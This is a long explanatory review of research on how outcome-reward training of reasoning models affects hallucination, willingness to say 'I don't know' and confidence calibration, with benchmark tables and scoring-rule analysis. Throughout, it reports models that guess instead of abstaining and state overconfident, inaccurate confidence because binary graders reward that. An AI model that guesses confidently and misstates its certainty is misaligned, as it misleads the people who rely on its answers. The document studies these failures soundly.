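A drop in accuracy need not mean more hallucination either, because a model that gets stuck in a loop hasn't necessarily stated anything false. Yao and colleagues found that 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses on TriviaQA contained repetitive reasoning, which sometimes continued until the model reached its length limit without answering. In another 4.3%, the final answer didn't match the reasoning. The base model showed neither fault. Since DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of the questions wrong, the two faults affected up to 12% of all questions, which could account for more than half of its 20-point fall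 in accuracy.

Forgetting probably does not explain the fall in DeepMath-Zero's accuracy. Reinforcement learning changed its parameters, on average, by about a fortieth as much as distillation changed Qwen3-14B's, yet Qwen3-14B lost far less accuracy. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed the most, and its accuracy rose.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) reports worse results on three different tests. TruthfulQA and the Chinese-language HalluQA contain questions that can lead a model to repeat a falsehood, and another language model judges whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model picks the correct one of two candidate answers. DeepSeek-R1, which had the full recipe, scored below V3 on all three: 45% against 53% on TruthfulQA, 52% against 71% on HaluEval-QA and 51% against 59% on HalluQA. R1 had done better than V3 on both of Yao and colleagues' tests.

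The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Many of Li and Ng's reasoning models are distilled, and Yao and colleagues also find that distillation alone does harm. OpenAI's o1 scored above GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests, so not every reasoning model they tested declined. The clearest conflict is over R1, and differences between the tests may explain it. Accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA measures how many facts a model can produce, so a model that reasons at length to recall an answer and always gives one will do well. TruthfulQA's original scoring counts declining to comment as truthful, so always answering can lower the score. R1 could therefore know more than V3 and also assert more falsehoods.

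Some of the scores are also far below chance. Random guessing would get 50% on HaluEval-QA, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 12% and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 38%. Ignorance alone can't produce scores this low. Either these models systematically preferred the false candidate, or many of their responses contained no usable choice. The largest drops in the paper may therefore be weak evidence about factual knowledge.

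Li and Ng also ran their own training on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Their method adds a check of each sentence of the reasoning against Wikipedia evidence, favouring sentences the evidence supports and penalising those it contradicts. It raised the HaluEval-QA score from 48% to 83% and stayed ahead of GRPO with only a right-or-wrong reward throughout training. This shows that checking the reasoning helps, but showing that the plain reward does harm would require comparing the plain GRPO run with the model it started from.

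The measured effect also depends on the comparison model. Yao and colleagues compared GLM-4-Z1-32B with a base model and saw accuracy rise on both tests. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the ordinary chat model from the same family. GLM-4-Z1-32B was one point more accurate than the chat model on TriviaQA, but it scored 57% against the chat model's 64% on NonambigQA, another set of short factual questions. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), still treats the effect of the full recipe as debated.

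### Confidence before and after training

Concern that post-training damages calibration is older than reasoning models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects. Before post-training, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the answer letters almost exactly matched how often those letters were right, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. These plots show output probabilities, not stated confidence, and GPT-4's reinforcement learning based the reward on which responses people prefer rather than on outcomes.

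*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports a similar change in one family of models built on Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on examples were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences was significantly worse. Preference training can therefore damage calibration without any right-or-wrong reward. If a commercial model was trained on both preferences and right-or-wrong rewards, either could have caused its overconfidence.

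To measure the effect of outcome-reward training directly, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, by GRPO on competition maths problems. They tested it on the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths contest, with eight attempts per question. During training, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

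The model was badly overconfident before training, as were the other models that Ma and colleagues tested on maths contests, all with an ECE above 0.3. Training made this somewhat worse. If the model was overconfident in every group and both measurements cover the same answers, its accuracy must have risen by about five points while its confidence rose by about ten. The fall in variance also made good answers harder to distinguish from bad ones.

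Yao and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. They estimated confidence from how often the most common answer came up in ten attempts at each TriviaQA question. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, trained with the full recipe. It also rose for two distilled models, from 0.110 to 0.183 in the worse case.

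DeepMath-Zero's problem was probably not growing certainty. It answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so the most common answer to a question made up at most about half of its responses on average, far below the 0.98 in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The domain may explain some of the difference, since Ma and colleagues trained and tested their model on maths, while DeepMath-Zero was trained on maths and tested on trivia. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, ordinary outcome-reward training lowered ECE on the task it covered and raised it on others.

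### Why reasoning models can still state confidence better

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models usually give better confidence estimates than non-reasoning ones, which suggests that outcome-reward training does not always ruin calibration. They asked models to answer a question and then choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike.

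| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 72% | 0.129 | 0.77 | 52% | 0.297 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73% | 0.042 | 0.78 | 49% | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| OR1-Preview | 74% | 0.052 | 0.80 | 47% | 0.219 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4-32B | 81% | 0.084 | 0.68 | 64% | 0.246 | 0.64 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 82% | 0.029 | 0.78 | 57% | 0.209 | 0.72 |

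On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models in the table were better calibrated than their counterparts despite being less accurate, so higher accuracy doesn't explain these gains.

The Qwen rows also help to separate the effect of outcome-reward training from the effect of learning to reason. R1-Distill-Qwen learned to reason by imitating R1's examples, and that step brought most of the improvement in ECE. Another developer, Skywork, then trained R1-Distill-Qwen further with outcome rewards to produce OR1-Preview. On these two tests, OR1-Preview's ECE is slightly worse and its AUROC slightly better, so the additional reinforcement learning had little effect on either measure.

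Yoon and colleagues then cut the passages in which R1-Distill-Qwen considered alternatives or went back on a step, leaving only the steps that led directly to the same answer. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. With no reasoning at all it was 0.150, no better than the ordinary Qwen model's 0.129. Cutting the part where the model assessed its own confidence made much less difference. When they showed the ordinary GLM-4 model three examples of the exploratory style, its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 without any further training. Models seem to use the doubts they raise while reasoning to set their final confidence percentage, whatever kind of training they have had.

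Qwen3-32B can reason or answer directly, which should make it an ideal test. In the paper's main tables, however, its figures with reasoning on are identical to those of another model, QwQ-32B, on every measure. One of the two rows was probably copied by mistake, and the count of 33 out of 36 includes both rows.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when allowed to reason more, especially on questions they got wrong. Mei and colleagues then had a model read the first round of reasoning and state its confidence in the answer again, in some versions instructing it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for o3-mini and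 R1 but worsened it for Claude.

These findings are compatible with Yoon and colleagues' results. Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so their results show that these models are overconfident, but not whether they are more overconfident than other models. Yoon and colleagues also report that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely states a confidence below 55%. The two papers differ more over the length of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at successive points and found that calibration improved as the reasoning got longer. But when they forced the models to continue past the point where they would normally stop, calibration did not reliably improve further. Some reasoning reveals doubts, but much more of it may mostly add arguments for the model's existing answer.

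### When the effects recur

Longer reasoning when answering doesn't seem to be the main source of extra hallucinations. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on small artificial worlds whose facts are fully known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off and 4.8% to 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated on 7.2% without reasoning and 7.7% to 8.1% with it. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 20% to between 24% and 27%.

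*PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about terms and entities that do not exist, also finds no rise in hallucination with a larger reasoning budget, but it does find that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but they failed more often when a question assumed it existed and asked for its meaning, date or place. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) reports a similar gap for images. Eight reasoning models did worse on tests of visual perception than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on.

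The most consistent effect of training is that models lose the tendency to abstain. This happens in models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters when every training problem has an answer and "I don't know" never earns a reward. Changing a tenth of the problems reversed the loss in three of Song and colleagues' four models. Distillation can also produce it, so the reward is not the only cause.

The evidence that outcome-reward training increases overconfidence is narrower. Ma and colleagues observed an increase in one 8-billion-parameter model on a hard maths contest, but further outcome-reward training left OR1-Preview's calibration on trivia almost unchanged. Factual accuracy falls mostly when models go through only part of the training pipeline, either reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model or distillation alone. Models trained with the full pipeline tend to recall slightly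 more facts, but R1's results suggest that they can still become more likely to assert something false.

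## Why would a right-or-wrong reward lead a model to guess with confidence?

A right-or-wrong reward favours guessing because a guess is sometimes right, while "I don't know" never earns anything. The reward explains the confidence less well, because a given answer gets the same reward however sure the model claims to be.

The best-known account of why models guess is by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to false statements, and that developers then judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score.

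### How pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Writing is harder, because avoiding every error in effect requires recognising it. Their theorem formalises this by using a language model's probabilities to judge whether text is valid.

Suppose there is a finite set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors, and that the training text comes from a distribution containing only valid ones. (If it contained errors too, one would expect the model to do worse.) The judge takes a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then:

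model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 arises because half the test is valid texts and half is errors. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. That error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the ones it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on texts that the judge rejects. The valid texts among them have a total probability of at most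 V/E, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest must fall on errors.

For a person whose birthday the model never saw in training, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge correctly rejects every error but wrongly rejects the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate for the model of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly its actual error rate.

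The theorem is consistent with a model that always replies "I don't know" and so never makes an error. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through this case in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*. The judge accepts only "I don't know" and rejects all other valid texts, so its error rate is close to 50%. But δ is close to 1, because the model puts all its probability on a phrase that is rare in the training text. The two terms cancel, so the theorem's minimum error rate for the model falls to about zero.

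To estimate how many facts a model will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model never saw. Other text doesn't help to predict them. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the missing dates as if they were picked at random after training, so no training method can do better than chance on them.

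The 20% minimum is approximate, and corrections lower it more for smaller datasets. The published formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, and about 8% for one trained on a million.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this minimum. It memorises every date in its training text and abstains on each question as often as that text does. When it does answer, it gives the memorised date if it has one and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would therefore not solve the problem, because the model would learn how often other writers abstain on a question rather than learning to abstain when it lacks the answer itself.

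Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). "Calibrated" in the title refers to the model's output probabilities, not the confidence it states. Suppose a model says "I don't know" about every birthday it never saw and, if pressed, gives a date with a stated confidence of 1 in 365. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its output probabilities no longer match the training text, so the theorem does not imply that it must hallucinate.

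Post-training can therefore remove hallucinations, which the preprint calls inevitable only for base models. Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that nothing in principle prevents developers from reducing them to zero. But calibrated confidence alone would not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence in each answer, and have a calibration error of zero.

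Models can also make mistakes when they aren't missing any facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. More reasoning can correct this sort of mistake, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. When a model lacks a fact, it can only guess or abstain.

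### Why abstaining never pays

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 1 or 0, scores every abstention 0, and scores at least one other response 1. Their Observation 1 is that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever the model believes about the answer.

An abstention always scores 0. Some other response scores 1, and since there are finitely many responses, at least one of them must have a chance above zero of being right. That response's expected score is therefore higher than the score for abstaining.

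If a model doesn't know a person's birthday, guessing any date has an expected score of 1/365. On 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses will get about 10 right and make 3,640 false statements. A model that abstains will make no false statements but score zero, so it ranks last on accuracy. Binary grading is equivalent to setting the confidence threshold t at 0.

The result depends on abstaining never being rewarded, so it doesn't apply to the unanswerable problems on which Song and colleagues rewarded "I don't know".

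To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine were binary and gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which are multiple-choice tests
- BIG-Bench Hard, which uses multiple choice or exact matching
- Omni-MATH and the hardest problems in MATH
- IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions
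- SWE-bench, in which a software fix must pass a set of tests
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a much larger collection that includes some tests on which "I don't know" is the right answer. The survey also predates AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Anthropic's use of a similar net score in 2026. The survey supports the claim that the most prominent tests of 2025 favoured guessing, but not the claim that every developer still relies on such tests.

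### Choosing models that guess and training models to guess

The survey concerns how developers choose between models. They use benchmark scores to compare training data, architectures and algorithms, so they may keep a change that raises accuracy by making a model guess more. This could happen whatever reward they use in training. The claim that a binary reward in reinforcement learning teaches a model to guess is a separate one.

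People often merge the claim about training with the claim about evaluation. The preprint's abstract attributes the problem to "training and evaluation procedures" together, as does OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues. In his talk, Vempala said that current evaluations are binary, and then that post-training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models together as incentives to guess.

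Kalai and colleagues argue mainly for the claim about selection, and they train no model to test either claim. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version adds an experiment that only changes the instructions given to existing models.

If benchmark scores lead developers to choose models that guess, better benchmarks should help. If the training reward teaches guessing, developers have to change the reward, which they can do without waiting for better benchmarks. Song and colleagues' training runs support the claim that the reward teaches guessing. The evidence that developers select models that guess is more indirect. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors.

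Observation 1 applies to training with a binary reward, but it only identifies the best policy and doesn't show that training will reach it. That depends on the algorithm. In the earlier example of a railway station's opening year, GRPO gave "I don't know" an advantage of −0.58, the same as each wrong year. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the seven answers that named a year had a combined advantage of +0.58. Each wrong year became less likely, but overall the training step favoured naming a year over abstaining.

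This pressure is weak when the model has almost no chance of being right. Abbott's post *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, which rejects OpenAI's account, quotes its example of guessing an unknown birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The example works better for benchmarks than for training. If a model makes eight independent guesses at the birthday, there is only a 2% chance that any of them is right. In the other 98% of cases, every answer earns 0, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. If each guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, about 90% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

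A model therefore learns to guess mainly from questions it can sometimes answer, and the habit has to spread to questions it can't answer. This happened in Song and colleagues' models, which were trained only on maths but became less willing to abstain on factual questions too.

### Why o1 and o3 could differ

Even if OpenAI used the same binary reward for o1 and o3, the two models could abstain at different rates, because the reward determines whether a model learns to abstain more or less often, while other parts of training determine by how much.

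One such factor is how often the model abstains at the start of training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model trained this way can learn only from confidence values it produces during training. The same should hold for abstentions. If a model never says "I don't know" during training, the reward can neither discourage that answer further nor bring it back. If a model abstains often at first, its abstention rate has further to fall, and longer training gives the reward more time to lower it.

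The effect also depends on the training questions. A model trained only on maths and code receives no direct reward for guessing facts about people, so its behaviour on PersonQA depends on how far the habit of guessing carries over to other subjects. Some training sets may also include questions where abstaining is rewarded. Developers can add other stages, before or after the outcome-reward stage, that teach a model to admit ignorance.

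Abstention can change a great deal without much change in knowledge. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with the usual prompt, then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
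| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the new instructions, the two models were almost indistinguishable. About 9% of the answers GPT-5-mini had been withholding were right, a better estimate than the 4% obtained earlier by comparing it with o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had nearly the same knowledge as o4-mini but a very different policy for when to answer. The step from o1 to o3 could be a similar change in the opposite direction.

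More recent models can also differ widely on the same task. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age from an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4 never refused. With no information about where the texts came from, DeepSeek was right 23% of the time and stated an average confidence of 88%, while Sol was right 63% of the time and stated 64%. Three texts are too few to establish how the models behave in general.

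### A reward that ignores stated confidence

Suppose a model answers "1887" and adds either "95% sure" or "20% sure". If the reward depends only on the year, both responses earn 1 if the year is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues correctly write that an overconfident "best guess" is optimal under binary grading, but the same guess with an honest "20% sure" earns the same reward. Their Observation 1 therefore explains why a model guesses, but not why it sounds confident.

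A model's confidence is easier to explain if the grader responds to tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models can learn to seem confident and fluent because reward models favour such answers. In that case, the confidence comes from a flaw in the grader that an answer key for maths problems does not have.

Ma and colleagues prove that training a model for accuracy also raises its average confidence if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because the right answers become more frequent. When a model is overconfident, this works against any attempt to lower its confidence, which they call a gradient conflict.

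But their result does not show that the model becomes more overconfident on its training questions. Suppose it states 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. If training replaces wrong responses with right ones on 10% of questions, accuracy rises by ten points but average confidence rises by only one, so the gap between them shrinks. As long as each response keeps the same stated confidence, replacing wrong responses with right ones can never raise average confidence faster than accuracy, because the two confidence levels can differ by at most 100 points.

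For the gap to grow, confidence has to rise for some other reason, or spread to questions on which accuracy doesn't improve. Ma and colleagues suggest that it might spread because a model trained to be nearly certain on one question will also be nearly certain on slightly different ones, even if the difference changes the right answer. This would fit Damani and colleagues' finding that calibration improved on the trained task and worsened on others.

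### Concentrating on one answer

A binary reward affects output probabilities more directly. Suppose a model's evidence supports four possible years with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If it draws its answers in those proportions, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% of the time. If it always gives the most likely year, it is right 40% of the time. Training on this reward therefore pushes the output probability of that year towards 100%, far above the model's 40% accuracy.

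Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that the best policy under a binary reward puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that always giving the same correct response is one of the best policies. If several responses are correct, such as two valid proofs, any mixture of them also earns the full reward. To maximize the reward, the model must still stop giving wrong responses, and on a question with one short answer this means giving that answer every time.

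Their measurements show why it helps to distinguish output probabilities from stated confidence. The figures below are averages over five sets of maths problems, measured before and after GRPO. The overconfidence column gives positive calibration error.

| Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
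| Stated percentages | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

After training, overconfidence was higher in the model's output probabilities but lower in its stated percentages. If the model's stated confidence was too high throughout, it rose from about 90% to 95% while accuracy rose by 11 points, so the gap shrank. The percentages still became less useful, because their AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. The overconfidence figures need some caution because under the paper's definition they can't exceed ECE, yet the figure for output probabilities after training is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident answers.

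### Likelihood training and reward training

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes overconfidence to a difference in training objectives. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples maximise the likelihood of the training data, so a model does best when its probabilities match how often each label occurs. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so it keeps adding probability to any answer that scores above average, even when the advantage is slight.

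To test this, they trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 35,000 examples by fine-tuning, by GRPO with a binary reward, and by DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They measured confidence from the model's output probabilities, not from percentages it stated. On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the label the model chose. On maths and trivia, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No".

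| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GRPO slightly improved ECE and left AUROC almost unchanged, so their figures don't support their conclusion that GRPO, like DPO, makes confidence less reliable. They attribute the better ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment includes no measurement from before reinforcement learning. It shows that fine-tuning can repair poor calibration and that more GRPO with a binary reward leaves most of the miscalibration in place.

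The trivia results are more revealing. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are the four middle groups:

| Group, from least to most confident | GRPO: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | Fine-tuning: confidence | Fine-tuning: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0% | 30% | 31% | 23% |
| Fifth | 1% | 44% | 46% | 44% |
| Sixth | 96% | 67% | 64% | 64% |
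| Seventh | 100% | 79% | 78% | 81% |

After GRPO training, the model assigned a probability near 0 to its answers in the fifth group being right, although 44% were. It was underconfident there and overconfident in the next group. The reward explains this pattern, because it was 1 if the model's "Yes" or "No" was correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a 44% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.56 for "No" and 0.44 for "Yes", so the best policy is always to say "No". Above 50%, the best policy is always to say "Yes". A binary reward for judging answers therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 0 or 1, with a jump near 50%.

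Reinforcement learning does not necessarily have this effect. The likelihood objective scores the model's probability, while the reward in this experiment scored only the final verdict. A reward that scored the stated probability could give a different result.

Two other papers suggest that a reward for correctness leaves existing overconfidence in place. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO made models on average 3% more accurate than fine-tuning did, but fine-tuning gave more reliable confidence. The GRPO models' confidence stayed clustered near 100%, almost as it was before training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on three small models, which were most overconfident when trained with a reward for correctness alone. This comparison can't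 show whether that reward created the overconfidence or failed to remove it.

### Objections to the incentive theory

The Algorithmic Bridge, in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues largely concede this, writing that they are not the first to notice the problem with binary grading and tracing penalties for errors back to work from 1970. They present two ideas as new: the link between writing and judging text, and the proposal to change the main benchmarks and tell models how each benchmark scores errors.

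One argument is that hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, because later training can teach a model to abstain. This is a reply to writers who hold that hallucinations are inevitable in all models, in which case changing incentives could achieve little.

Kalai and colleagues argue that web search and better reasoning will not bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions, such as a person's unlisted birthday, will remain unanswerable. They add that Observation 1 applies to any model, including one that searches, so a binary grader still favours a guess when the search fails. Search can make these cases rarer, though, and the incentive would then cause fewer false answers.

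A developer could also leave the main benchmarks alone and add separate tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score worse on most of the tests that attract attention. They cite Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks had not been widely adopted. Their argument is about what developers care about, which the survey of scoring rules can't show.

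Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out much of what a careful speaker does, such as hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the question means. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that three categories are better than only right and wrong. A grader that uses the three categories still gives "1887, I think" the same score as "definitely 1887", so it can discourage bad guesses but not a confident tone.

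## Does penalising errors or paying for "I don't know" reduce guessing?

Penalising errors reduces guessing. When researchers train a model with a reward that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer, wrong answers often fall by more than half, though the model usually gives fewer right answers too. If the penalty is too large, the model may abstain on every question. A model trained with one penalty tends to behave the same way when its instructions state a different one, although a 2026 training method has partly fixed this.

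### The threshold rule

With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, a penalty of L puts the confidence threshold t at L / (1 + L). To get a chosen threshold, one can turn this around and set the penalty at t / (1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Suppose a model is 30% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another:

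| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 30% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The model should give both answers when t is 0, only the one it is more confident in when t is 0.5 or 0.75, and neither when t is 0.9. (The 2025 preprint on why models hallucinate misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, in a paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

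Giving credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, answering gives a higher expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is above t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version in prompts because it is easier to follow. For example, if abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% sure.

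The rule describes a test-taker who knows p and tries to maximise their score. A language model may misjudge p, or may never have learned to act on it.

### Telling models how errors are scored

The simplest way to apply the rule is to state the scoring scheme in the question. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. With a closed rubric, the question doesn't mention the scoring. They compared the two on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

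They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Their method was a consistency check in which the model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score without and with the check. With a penalty of 0 for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy, and with a penalty of 1, it is right answers minus wrong ones.

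| Model | Closed, penalty 0 | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 0 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But going by the first two columns, Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per 100 questions, while its right answers fell by 10. With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including 3 and 9.

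The result at penalty 0 is less surprising given that the instructions there told the model never to abstain, so it used the check to choose the better of its two answers. The check also helps at penalty 1 when the question doesn't mention the scoring, so penalising errors is enough to make the check worth adopting. Stating the penalty helps because models adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score at penalty 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the scoring, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

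The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less adjustment. They gave 11 frontier models school maths problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and neither figure changed much as the penalty rose. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. The SimpleQA results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, at least for factual questions. Overconfidence could also explain the flat abstention rates, because a model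 that is 99.9% sure of its answer does best to give it even at a penalty of 100.

Neither experiment shows what happens when the penalty is part of the training reward.

### Training with a penalty

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

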